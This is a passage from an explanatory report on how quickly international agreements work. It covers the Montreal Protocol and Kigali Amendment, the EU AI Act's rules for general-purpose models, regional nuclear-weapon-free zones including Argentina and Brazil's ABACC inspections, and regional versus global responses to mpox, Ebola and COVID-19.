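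Poorer countries also needed money to replace equipment. In 1990 members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra costs that developing countries face in switching to other chemicals. The fund made joining cheaper for countries that would face the trade limits if they stayed outside.

The most important reason for the treaty's speed is a procedure called adjustment. To tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, members first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The change then binds every member about six months after official notification, with no new ratification and no right to opt out. In practice members have relied on consensus, but a government that objects knows the others could outvote it.

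Adding a new chemical is slower, because it requires an amendment that each country must ratify. HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, though they do not damage the ozone layer. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed limits on them in 2009, but governments did not adopt these until October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported that 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment by November 2026. This slower route has still produced some results. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

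The selection problem applies to this treaty too. Downs and colleagues pointed out that most of the early cuts in CFC emissions came before countries ratified the protocol, which fits Barrett's view that it added little to what countries were doing separately. This is a serious objection to crediting the treaty with the first 50% cut. However, companies may cut early because they expect a treaty, and members later went well beyond their original promises. Countries have now phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol covers. Cheaper substitutes helped, but binding deadlines also gave companies a reason to develop and sell them.

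Members met again in Kigali in November 2026 and adopted 22 decisions, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They agreed on $695 million for the fund from 2027 to 2029, only $360 million of it new money. AllAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the treaty's expert panel had estimated developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. The fund had a record $965 million for the previous three years, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

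Members made less progress on verification. The amount of HFC-23, one of the most potent of these gases, measured in the air still differs from what countries' reports imply. Members asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged governments to share their data voluntarily, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. Under this treaty, members can tighten a deadline within a year but may need much longer to improve how they check compliance.

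### The EU AI Act

A bloc can be slow even if no member has a veto. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 governments, must both approve them. A law like the AI Act passes in the Council if at least 15 countries representing at least 65% of the EU's population support it. Once adopted, it applies throughout the EU without national ratification, even in a country whose government voted against it.

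The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. It banned a few uses and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that selects job applicants. General-purpose models fitted poorly into this scheme because they have no single intended use. The same model can write computer code and answer medical questions.

Governments had begun discussing general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but ChatGPT's success made the gap much more obvious. Parliament proposed specific duties for such models in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that autumn, and negotiators did not reach a deal until December.

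Under the final law, all developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. They must also document each model, unless it is free and open-source and poses no "systemic risk". Developers whose models pose such a risk must assess and reduce it, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can change this threshold itself, unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months, so the EU can update it without reopening the whole law.

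The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put AI systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use the output of their systems. This gives the EU some leverage over developers who want access to its market. But it exempts military and national-security uses, as well as most research and testing before a product's release, so it leaves out some activities that might lead to a catastrophe.

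Companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the banned uses. Developers who break the rules on general-purpose models can face fines of up to €15 million or 3%. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fines are €1.4 billion and €600 million.

The bans applied from February 2025, and the rules on general-purpose models followed in August 2025, more than four years after the original proposal. The Commission could enforce those rules from August 2026, and developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

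The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order its developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market, and impose fines. It has had these powers for only a few months, and its investigations usually take much longer. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine almost two years later. So it is too early to judge whether enforcement of the AI Act will make frontier AI safer.

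Meanwhile the EU has delayed the high-risk duties. The first were due in August 2026, but standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies needed to show compliance. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). From December 2026, the law also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

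The EU took more than three years to pass the Act but only about eight months to amend it. The procedures that let a bloc tighten its rules quickly also let it loosen or postpone them.

### What makes an agreement fast?

The voting rule can matter more than the number of members. UN climate talks require consensus, and the 2026 conference ended on 22 November without agreement on its main text (PortNews, *COP31 fails to agree climate pact as IMO resumes shipping emissions talks*, 2026). The IMO also has a nearly worldwide membership, but two-thirds of the parties present and voting can change its pollution rules. After its limit on sulphur in ship fuel took effect in 2020, the average sulphur content of fuel burned on the open ocean fell nearly tenfold, according to a study described by the Air Pollution & Climate Secretariat.

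Majority voting is not always enough to change rules quickly. In October 2025, IMO members disagreed over a planned system for pricing greenhouse gas emissions from ships, so they postponed it by a year. A majority can overrule a few objectors, but it may hesitate if they are powerful or their cooperation is essential.

Ratification is often the slowest stage, and the effect of size depends on how many ratifications the treaty needs. Suppose each country takes between zero and ten years to ratify, with every delay in that range equally likely and independent of the others:

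| Ratifications needed | Size of group | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 15 | 6.3 years |
| Two thirds | 150 | 6.6 years |
| Any sixteen | 30 | 5.2 years |
| Any sixteen | 150 | 1.1 years |

If two thirds of a treaty's members must ratify it, a group of 15 waits almost as long as a group of 150. If the treaty needs a fixed number of ratifications, such as sixteen, the larger group is much faster because it is more likely to include that many countries that ratify quickly, although sixteen may be too few to reduce the danger much. The air convention's protocols needed sixteen ratifications each, and its amendments need two thirds, so a smaller group would have done little to speed up either. Officials can make emergency decisions, such as declaring an outbreak, without this wait because they already have the authority.

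Members can avoid most of the delay for technical changes as well, if they agree to a quicker procedure in advance. The Montreal Protocol has such a procedure for chemicals it already covers, and the AI Act has one for its computing threshold. A sister protocol to Gothenburg, on toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, has a milder version. Members still adopt changes to most of its annexes by consensus. Under an amendment published by the UK government (2024), a change then takes effect a year after notification for countries that have accepted the procedure and do not object.

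Shared data speeds up negotiations in groups of any size, because governments that trust the same measurements have fewer facts to dispute. Such data is harder to produce in a large, unequal group, where some members cannot measure their own emissions well. Richer members can pay for equipment and training, as they have through the Montreal Protocol's fund.

Small groups have the clearest advantage when every government must consent to a text. They may also find it easier to give up vetoes. EU countries accept majority votes on a wide range of subjects, partly because they have built common courts and institutions over decades. Nearly 200 countries accepted something similar for ozone, but only for a short list of chemicals. A global agreement may therefore adapt as fast as a regional one if its subject is narrow and technical. Its founders would need to settle the procedure early, as the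 Montreal negotiators did in 1987. They were asking for only a 50% cut at the time, so governments had less to fear from a binding vote.

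## Why did regional nuclear agreements work in Latin America and stall in the Middle East?

In the 1960s Latin American governments needed a way to start an agreement before every country that mattered was ready for it, a problem similar to the one the Montreal negotiators solved twenty years later. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, signed in Mexico City in 1967, bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, and all 33 states in the region now belong to it. Middle Eastern governments have discussed a similar ban since 1974 but have no treaty.

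### A ban that could start without everyone

The treaty grew out of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war. In Article 1 (reproduced in ABACC, 2016), members promise not to test, use, make or acquire nuclear weapons. They also promise not to receive, store or deploy them on anyone's behalf, which rules out another deployment like the one in Cuba. Members may still have nuclear power stations, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects.

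Negotiators disagreed about when the ban should take effect. Mexico wanted it to start at once, while Brazil wanted to wait until everyone had joined. The compromise is now Article 29 in the amended text, NTI's *Treaty of Tlatelolco*. It sets four conditions:

1. Every state in the region ratifies the treaty.
2. Every outside state that governs territory in the region ratifies Protocol I, which extends the ban to that territory.
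3. Every nuclear power ratifies Protocol II, in which it promises to respect the ban and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members.
4. The members conclude inspection agreements with the IAEA.

Any state could waive these conditions for itself and be bound by the treaty without waiting for the others. Mexico and El Salvador were the first to be bound, in April 1968. Without the waiver, the treaty would not have taken effect until Cuba, the last state in the region to join, ratified it in 2002.

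The treaty did not bind Brazil and Argentina, the two countries in the region most able to build a bomb, until 1994. Brazil ratified it in 1968 but did not waive its conditions for entry into force, and Argentina signed but did not ratify. Most of the early members had no weapons programme to give up, so it is hard to credit the treaty with their restraint.

The waiver did ensure that a working treaty existed when Argentina and Brazil changed their minds. Members were also willing to amend the treaty. One of its original rules had kept out Guyana and Belize because Latin American states had long claimed their territory. In 1991 members replaced that rule with one based on United Nations membership (the text is in Tractatenblad, the Dutch government's treaty series). A year later they gave the IAEA sole responsibility for special inspections, a change that Argentina and Brazil wanted before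 they joined.

### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil refused for decades to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which five states may keep nuclear weapons and all other members renounce them. They considered it discriminatory. Both also built plants to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In 1983 Argentina announced that it had enriched uranium, and Brazil did the same in 1987. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material by enriching the uranium further, and neither country let international inspectors into its plant.

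They moved towards inspection in small steps:

| Year | Step | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | They settle a dispute, also involving Paraguay, over dams on the Paraná river | Both military |
| 1980 | They sign an agreement on nuclear cooperation | Both military |
| 1985 | Their presidents issue a joint declaration on nuclear policy | Both civilian |
| 1987–88 | Each president visits the other country's enrichment plant | Both civilian |
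| 1990 | They agree to a common system of accounting for nuclear material | Both civilian |
| 1991 | They create ABACC, a joint inspection agency, and sign an agreement with it and the IAEA | Both civilian |
| 1994 | The four-party agreement takes effect, and both come under Tlatelolco | Both civilian |

Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. By then, the two countries had been inspecting each other for several years.

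ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, has its headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. It has a small permanent staff and borrows about a hundred inspectors from the two countries' nuclear institutions. The system works like a bank audit:

1. The operator of each plant records how much nuclear material it holds, receives and ships.
2. The national authority collects these records and sends them to ABACC, which passes reports to the IAEA.
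3. ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. They count and weigh material, take samples, and check seals and cameras.
4. IAEA inspectors, often on the same visit, make measurements of their own and reach a separate conclusion.

How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. Under the IAEA's usual standards, inspectors try to detect a diversion within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. ABACC carries out roughly a hundred inspections a year across Argentina and Brazil, some at short notice.

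Inspectors from a neighbouring country have a strong reason to look carefully, because their own country would be the first to suffer if the other secretly built a bomb. They are also experts from a similar nuclear programme. Each country learns about the other's plants and reveals its own, so neither reveals more than it learns.

### What the IAEA adds

Argentina and Brazil might agree to overlook each other's violations if both wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. Even if they were honest, Chile or the United States would have little reason to believe them. The IAEA brings inspectors from other countries and can report violations to the UN Security Council.

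A second inspectorate also catches some of what the first one misses. If each has a 70% chance of detecting a diversion, and those chances are independent, at least one will detect it 91% of the time. If they rely on the same cameras and samples, the figure could stay close to 70%. The two agencies share some equipment to save money, so the benefit of having both depends on how independent the IAEA's measurements are.

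ABACC and the IAEA also have to coordinate a good deal. In 2024 they held their 38th coordination meeting, and the two committees that oversee the four-party agreement also met, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). ABACC reported that six inspectors from each agency trained together in December 2025 on procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants. The senior committee met again in Rio in November 2026 (ABACC, 2026).

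The arrangement has gaps. In 2004 Brazil, citing commercial secrets, refused to let inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, and it took months to agree on an inspection method that left parts of the machines hidden. Neither Brazil nor Argentina has accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to places where a government has declared no nuclear material. The system is therefore much better at detecting theft from a known plant than at finding a secret one. Brazil is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine. The four-party agreement allows special procedures for the submarine's fuel, and Brazil and the IAEA have been negotiating those procedures since 2022.

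Western Europe had built a regional inspectorate more than thirty years earlier. Under the 1957 Euratom treaty, inspectors employed by what is now the European Commission check civilian nuclear material throughout the European Union. They work for a common institution, whereas ABACC's inspectors come from the two national programmes. A 1973 agreement brought in the IAEA, which had to be able to verify Euratom's findings independently.

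Euratom does not ban nuclear weapons. Its inspectors check that material goes to the use its owner has declared, and they have no authority over material intended for defence. France was a founding member and tested its first bomb in 1960. Good regional inspection could coexist with a growing arsenal because the members had never agreed to give up nuclear weapons.

### The Middle East's missing first step

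Iran and Egypt proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East to the UN General Assembly in 1974. In 1990, Egypt proposed that the zone also ban chemical and biological weapons. In 1995, the members of the NPT endorsed a Middle Eastern zone as part of the deal that extended the treaty indefinitely.

Israel is outside the NPT and neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, a policy described in The Times of Israel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of weapons*. Independent researchers estimate that it has about 90 warheads. All the other states in the proposed zone have joined the NPT, so a new ban would repeat an existing commitment for most of them but require Israel to give up its most powerful weapons.

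The main dispute in the Middle East is over the order of steps. Israel has long argued that peace and recognition must come first, followed by smaller confidence-building measures and finally disarmament. Egypt and other Arab states reply that Israel should join the NPT now, because a nuclear monopoly makes a fair peace harder to reach. Under the other's plan, each side would have to give up its main bargaining advantage before it knows what the other will do. Regional arms-control talks in the early 1990s broke down over this disagreement, and a conference planned for 2012 did not take place.

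Rivals can sometimes solve such a problem by exchanging small concessions. Argentina and Brazil began with visits and shared research, and either could have stopped at any point without losing much. Israel would find it harder to start this way, because even the first inspection would reveal what it has kept secret. Inspectors would also need to know how much fissile material Israel had ever produced. If they estimated that it had produced enough for 80 to 100 warheads and it handed over 80, they could not tell whether it had kept another 20.

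Inspectors can verify that a country has disarmed if its government cooperates, as they did in South Africa. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined the NPT in 1991, and the IAEA then spent about two years checking its production records. But South Africa had already decided to disarm, and its main security worries were easing as the Cold War ended.

### Where the UN conference stands

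In 2018 the General Assembly set up a conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, at the Arab League's initiative (Stein, *Another Arab Bid to Establish a Weapons of Mass Destruction Free Zone*, 2019). Its mandate is to meet for a week every year until it completes a binding treaty (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The conference decides by consensus, and a campaigner quoted in *Despite Halting Progress, UN Continues its Push for a Nuclear-Weapons-Free Zone* (Global Issues, 2019) argued that Israel would therefore lose nothing by attending.

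That is right about the formal risk, since Israel could block any decision it disliked. But doing so every year could hurt it politically, and other states might take its attendance as acceptance of the agenda.

At the sixth session, in November 2025, 22 of the 24 members attended, all except Israel and Comoros, according to UNIDIR's *Sixth Session of the Conference on the Establishment of a Middle East*. In the United Nations' *Report of the Conference on the Establishment of a Middle East Zone* (2025), the members called Israel's continued absence a key challenge and noted that the United States was the only invited observer that had never come. They also said that confidence-building must not become a pretext for delaying disarmament, which comes close to rejecting Israel's preferred sequence. They condemned Israel's military attacks and called for Security Council action. Whatever their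 merits, these positions gave Israel little reason to attend.

Oman chaired the seventh session, which was scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026, according to the Omani Foreign Ministry's *Oman chairs meeting for Conference on a Middle East Weapons of Mass* (2026). Members had spent the year discussing basic elements of a treaty, such as prohibitions, declarations and verification. According to Kuwait News' *دولة الكويت*, Kuwait's ambassador said the two main dangers were the secrecy around Israel's capabilities and the unresolved questions about Iran's nuclear programme. He also condemned Iranian attacks on Kuwait, other Gulf states and Jordan.

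Iran's representative blamed Israel and Western double standards, according to the Iranian outlet ABNA's *Iran's UN envoy criticizes Western double standards over nuclear non-proliferation*. He condemned the American and Israeli attacks on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, and the neighbouring countries that had provided bases for them. Even the governments that attend have recently been on opposite sides of a war, so an effective zone would need more than Israel's presence.

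The willing states could probably write a treaty that copied Tlatelolco's waiver and took effect without Israel. It might add regional inspections to those under the NPT, which would be useful if the treaty covered Iran, whose nuclear programme worries its neighbours. But it would leave Israel's nuclear arsenal, the only known one in the region, untouched. It would also weaken the Arab governments' bargaining position, since they have treated further commitments of their own as something to offer in return for Israel's.

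### When the outside nuclear powers do not sign

A regional ban on nuclear weapons addresses two dangers. The first is that members might build or host the weapons, which they can prevent by keeping their own promises. The second is that outside powers might attack members with nuclear weapons or bring such weapons into the region, and a treaty can reduce that danger only if those powers accept it. Southeast Asia's ban has dealt with the first danger but not the second.

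Ten Southeast Asian states signed the Bangkok Treaty in December 1995, and it entered into force in March 1997, according to Fulcrum's *Why China Supports the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*. Under its protocol, the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises would promise to respect the treaty and not to use nuclear weapons against members or anywhere in the zone, according to NTI's *Southeast Asian Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone (SEANWFZ) Treaty*.

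The zone is unusually large because it includes members' continental shelves and their exclusive economic zones, which can reach about 370 kilometres from the coast. These waters include busy routes for warships and submarines, and parts of the South China Sea that several governments claim. A promise not to use nuclear weapons "within" such a zone could stop a submarine there from firing at a target thousands of kilometres away. The protocol could therefore limit where the nuclear powers can launch weapons from, as well as barring nuclear attacks on the ten member countries.

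All five nuclear powers seemed ready to sign in July 2012, but France, Britain and Russia submitted reservations. The Phnom Penh Post reported that France's reservation was about self-defence, while Russia's covered its armed forces, its allies and transit through the zone. The Southeast Asian states called off the signing. In 2016 the five powers again said they were ready to sign "at the soonest possible time", according to the Carnegie Endowment. In a submission to a UN study that began in 2025, ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, described its zone as the only one whose protocol the nuclear powers had not signed and ratified.

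According to Malaysia's foreign minister, China promised in July 2025 to sign the treaty on Southeast Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone without reservations, while the United States was still reviewing the text (TRT World, *China to sign treaty on Southeast Asia nuclear weapons free zone*). Southeast Asian governments have considered letting each nuclear power sign separately if it makes no reservations (Malaysiakini, *Asean welcomes nuclear weapon states to sign anti-nuclear treaty*). That would resemble Tlatelolco's waiver, since one willing power could join without waiting for the others. But China's signature would not restrict American or Russian submarines.

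Latin American governments took the other side of this bargain. All five nuclear powers had ratified Tlatelolco's Protocol II by 1979, but several attached declarations stating how they interpreted it. Members have been trying to get those declarations removed ever since. At a meeting in November 2022, they again asked for the declarations to be reviewed or withdrawn, according to NTI's *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*.

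States can still disagree about compliance after ratification. Britain had ratified both protocols when it went to war with Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982. In 2003 its government acknowledged that some of its warships had sailed with nuclear depth charges aboard, but insisted that it had not broken the treaty because the weapons never entered the islands' territorial waters.

A promise that all five nuclear powers sign with reservations is probably worth more than one without reservations that none of them has signed. The Southeast Asian states could reasonably answer that some reservations would make the promise meaningless. The Middle Eastern conference will face the same choice. Its members already say that the nuclear powers should accept a protocol with no reservations or interpretative declarations, which Southeast Asia has sought since 2012.

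### Why did Argentina and Brazil change course?

Tlatelolco's design cannot explain much of the change, because Argentina and Brazil stayed outside the ban for 27 years even though its terms were available to them. ABACC's design is a more likely explanation, because it let them accept inspection as equals when both rejected the NPT, and gave their military and scientific establishments less to object to. But the two governments had to want inspection before they could design it, so ABACC may better explain why their cooperation lasted than why it began.

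Many accounts attribute nuclear cooperation between Argentina and Brazil to the return of civilian government, in 1983 and 1985 respectively. The new presidents wanted to control their armed forces, and an external threat would have strengthened the generals' claim to money and influence. The dates only partly support this explanation, because military governments settled the dispute over the dams and signed the first nuclear agreement, though mutual inspection came only under civilians. Democracy is clearly not enough to prevent proliferation, since India and Israel both acquired nuclear weapons under elected governments.

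By the end of the 1980s, Argentina and Brazil had an urgent economic reason to cooperate. Both had struggled with foreign debt since 1982, and annual inflation exceeded 1,000% in both in 1989 and 1990. In *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994), the political scientist Etel Solingen argued that governments seeking foreign trade and investment are more willing to accept regional nuclear agreements. Argentina and Brazil fit this well, as they founded the Mercosur trade bloc in the same year as ABACC. Poverty alone would have been a weak reason for restraint, since Pakistan and North Korea were poorer and still built bombs.

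Outside pressure at first united Argentina and Brazil in resistance. From 1978, the United States and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, restricted exports of nuclear fuel and equipment, and Argentina and Brazil responded by developing their own enrichment. By 1990 they wanted advanced technology that suppliers would increasingly sell only to countries under full international inspection. This helps to explain why they brought in the IAEA, whose approval mattered to suppliers, even though inspecting each other might have been enough to reassure them both.

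There may have been no nuclear race for ABACC to stop. Neither Argentina nor Brazil is known to have decided to build a bomb, and neither had enriched enough uranium for one. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), the political scientist Jacques Hymans argued that Argentina's leaders never wanted one. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) records a meeting of former officials from both countries, who remembered less fear of each other than the usual story of a nuclear race implies. But former officials have a reason to remember their programmes as peaceful. Brazil's armed forces had also dug a deep shaft that looked suited to a nuclear test at a base in the Amazon, and President Fernando Collor publicly closed it in 1990.

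If neither Argentina nor Brazil would have built a bomb, the agreement prevented less than its supporters claim, but it could still have been effective. Each country had an enrichment plant and reasons to suspect the other, and a later government might have seen its neighbour's secrecy as a reason to start a weapons programme. Mutual inspection makes that much less likely, and Brazil's enrichment today causes little alarm in Argentina.

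A combination of these explanations fits the dates best. The two countries settled their main territorial dispute and never came to depend on nuclear weapons for their security. Once relations had improved, civilian governments with urgent economic problems had good reasons to agree to inspections.

### What a region needs

The best-supported condition for a regional nuclear ban to work is that no state in the region is relying on a nuclear arsenal when the ban takes effect. The five regional zones, in Latin America, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia, have helped to keep nuclear weapons out, but none has yet disarmed a country that wanted to keep its weapons. South Africa dismantled its bombs before African governments signed their treaty in 1996. Kazakhstan had returned the Soviet warheads on its soil to Russia more than a decade before Central Asia's treaty of 2006.

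Mutual inspection seems to need governments that recognise each other and have similar secrets to reveal. Argentina and Brazil met both conditions and had settled their most serious dispute. In the Middle East, several governments do not recognise Israel, and inspections would require Israel to reveal far more than most of its neighbours. An agreement might balance this by also covering other weapons. Egypt, for example, has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

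A rule that lets willing states start early is useful if the reluctant ones may later change their minds. In Latin America it took decades to work, and it could not have made Argentina or Brazil join sooner. Inspectors from outside the region make members' promises credible to other countries, and outside nuclear powers determine how much protection members get from other countries' nuclear weapons.

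The evidence for these conditions comes from very few cases. There are only five zones, although they cover about 60% of UN members, according to Global Issues' *UN chief calls for nuclear weapons-free Middle East* (2021), and the later ones borrowed from Tlatelolco. Only one pair of rivals has ever created an agency like ABACC. Five possible causes, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and comparing Latin America with the Middle East shows only two of them. The two regions differ on nearly every cause, so no amount of detail about either can establish which difference was decisive.

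## Did regional bodies do better than global ones against epidemics?

Regional and global health bodies often respond to the same outbreak, so epidemics allow a more direct comparison than nuclear weapons do. These bodies warn governments, help them obtain vaccines and write rules for the next pandemic, and their record varies by task.

### Two mpox alarms in two days

Mpox is a viral disease, related to smallpox, that causes fever and a rash. WHO declared it a global emergency in July 2022, after it spread through countries where it had not appeared before, and ended the emergency in May 2023 because cases worldwide had fallen, although they were still rising in Africa. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, counted 7,146 suspected cases in 2022, 14,957 in 2023 and more than 17,000 by mid-August 2024, according to its announcement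 in Capital Ethiopia's *Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) Declares Mpox* (2024).

In July 2022, the African Union gave Africa CDC the power to declare an emergency for the continent, according to Devex's *How Africa CDC's newly approved autonomy can actually happen*. Until then, a government could declare an outbreak at home and WHO could declare an international emergency, but no body could declare a continental one. WHO had objected to the change in a briefing that warned African ministers of confusion, duplicated roles and risks to travel and trade, according to Jerving (2022), *WHO makes push to limit Africa CDC's power*.

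Africa CDC first used the power on 13 August 2024, and WHO declared its own emergency the next day:

| | Africa CDC | WHO |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Its director general, after consulting affected states | Its director-general, after consulting affected states |
| Who advises | A standing group of experts | A committee of experts called for the event |
| Test | A risk to other countries that needs immediate action across Africa | An extraordinary event that could spread between countries and needs an international response |
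| Money of its own | $10.4 million from the African Union | $1.45 million from an emergency fund |
| End of emergency | January 2026 | September 2025 |

Neither declaration lets its agency give governments orders. WHO issues recommendations, and Africa CDC coordinates the response and supports its members.

Fifteen of Africa CDC's 20 expert advisers met the day before it declared mpox a continental emergency. They broadened the definition of such an emergency in the agency's statute and drew up criteria in nine areas, from the severity of the disease to political considerations, according to allAfrica's *Mpox Outbreaks in Africa Constitute a Public Health Emergency of Continental Security* (2024). WHO's main concern was a new strain, clade 1b. Four countries bordering or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) had confirmed more than 100 cases of it within a month, according to PAHO's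 *WHO Director-General declares mpox outbreak a public health emergency of international concern* (2024).

Evaborhene (2026), in *From PHEIC to PHECs*, describes the African procedure as faster and WHO's as open to political delay. But Africa CDC declared its mpox emergency only one day before WHO did, which is weak evidence for that. Both agencies also acted late. Africa CDC already had the power to declare an emergency when WHO ended its first mpox emergency in May 2023, but didn't use it for another 15 months, while suspected cases kept rising. The regional alert did outlast the global one by about four months, which kept attention on a disease that was a greater concern in Africa than elsewhere.

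### What the declarations released

WHO said it needed $15 million immediately. Just over a week later it asked for $135 million for six months, according to UN News' *WHO seeks $135 million to defeat mpox*. The United States had promised the DRC $424 million in aid, including 50,000 vaccine doses, the week before the two declarations, according to Axios' *WHO declares international mpox emergency* (2024).

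Africa CDC also had a deal for over 215,000 doses with the EU's health emergency agency and the manufacturer Bavarian Nordic. Evaborhene cites this deal as evidence that the declaration mobilised resources, but on the day of the declaration the agency described the deal as already signed. WHO had also begun its accelerated vaccine approval a week earlier. The first doses reached the DRC on 5 September and vaccination began there on 5 October, more than seven weeks after the declarations.

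Africa CDC and WHO led the larger response jointly, through a single team with one plan and one budget that brought in 28 partner agencies. Muteba, Mercy and colleagues (2026), in *Mpox in Africa*, report that donors pledged more than $1.1 billion, of which the team could track $977 million. The DRC went from two testing laboratories to 27. By August 2025 the partners had delivered 3.1 million vaccine doses, but countries had administered only about a third of them. Angola had used 300 of its 67,000 doses, and Kenya had recorded no use of its 10,700.

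The figures cannot show how much of this the declarations caused. Muteba and colleagues compare Africa before and after August 2024, with no comparison group, and many of them work for the two agencies they assess. Confirmed cases rose from an average of 134 a week before the declarations to 937 a week in the second half of the first year after them, then fell. Part of the rise came from laboratories testing two thirds of suspected cases, up from under a third.

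### Ebola reversed the order

In May 2026 WHO declared an emergency over Ebola one day before Africa CDC did. The DRC and Uganda announced outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola, on 15 May. WHO's head declared an emergency on 17 May, the first time a director-general had done so before convening the expert committee, according to WHO (2026). Africa CDC had warned of regional spread on 15 May and brought together more than 130 participants the next day, according to its *Ebola Response* (2026). But its head consulted political leaders and waited for his expert group before declaring a continental emergency on 18 May.

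WHO could act within two days, despite having 194 members, because one official may decide.

Africa CDC found $2 million of its own money for the response, according to Africa CDC (2026). In June it launched a plan with WHO, for which they sought $518 million. A region that can declare an emergency by itself may still need outsiders to pay for nearly all of the response. The prompt alarm also did not contain the virus. On 20 October Nigeria became the fifth country with a confirmed case, according to Xinhua's *AU, Africa CDC leaders urge enhanced solidarity to contain expanding Ebola* (2026), and the outbreak had reached Central, East and West Africa.

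### Europe's failure in March 2020

The European Union is far richer than the African Union and has much stronger common institutions, yet its members failed to help each other at the start of COVID-19. In late February 2020 Italy asked for masks through the EU's system for mutual aid in disasters, and at first no member offered any. In early March France requisitioned the masks in its territory, and Germany banned most exports of protective equipment, even to other members. Governments then restored border controls with little coordination.

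The EU had run a disease agency since 2005 and had a joint purchasing agreement since 2014, but neither gave it a stock of masks to send. In mid-March the European Commission restricted exports from the EU as a whole, and the French and German governments eased their curbs on exports to other members. This shifted the restrictions from trade between members to trade with countries outside the EU.

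Countries in the same region are poorly placed to help each other when a shock hits them all within weeks. If a flood strikes one of ten countries, the other nine can spare pumps and boats. But when an epidemic leads all ten to expect full hospitals in the same month, none has masks to spare. Help may then have to come from further away, as when Italy received a planeload of supplies from China on 12 March 2020.

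### Three schemes for buying COVID-19 vaccines

In June 2020 France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands started to buy vaccines together. The European Commission soon took over the negotiations for all 27 EU members. It paid companies part of the price before anyone knew which vaccines would work, mostly from a €2.7 billion emergency fund, and members paid the rest as doses arrived. Buying jointly stopped members from bidding against each other and gave Malta access to the same contracts as Germany.

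WHO and two international vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, designed COVAX as a global pool through which rich and poor countries would buy vaccines together. This would spread the risk that a vaccine failed, and each country would receive doses for up to 20% of its people before any got more. But most rich governments signed their own contracts and treated COVAX as a charity or a backup. By the end of 2020 it had raised only about $2.4 billion for poorer countries.

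The African Union bought vaccine doses itself because COVAX deliveries were so late, Jerving reported. The Union's purchasing trust signed a contract with Johnson & Johnson in March 2021, and the African Export-Import Bank backed it with a $2 billion guarantee.

| | EU | African Union trust | COVAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 70% of adults vaccinated by the end of summer 2021 | A large part of the doses needed to vaccinate 60% of Africans | 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 |
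| Doses contracted | Up to 4.6 billion by November 2021 | Up to 400 million from Johnson & Johnson, later up to 110 million from Moderna | Nearly 2 billion by December 2020 |
| First deliveries | December 2020 | August 2021 | February 2021 |
| Doses delivered | About 950 million by the end of 2021 | About 40 million by early February 2022 | Over 900 million by the end of 2021 |

COVAX delivered almost as many doses as the EU received, but the 92 poorer economies it mainly served had more than eight times as many people. Most of its doses also came late, with only about 240 million delivered by early September 2021. COVAX had relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and the Indian government halted vaccine exports that March to deal with a severe wave of infections at home. By the end of 2021, about 70% of people in the EU were fully vaccinated, compared with about 9% in Africa.

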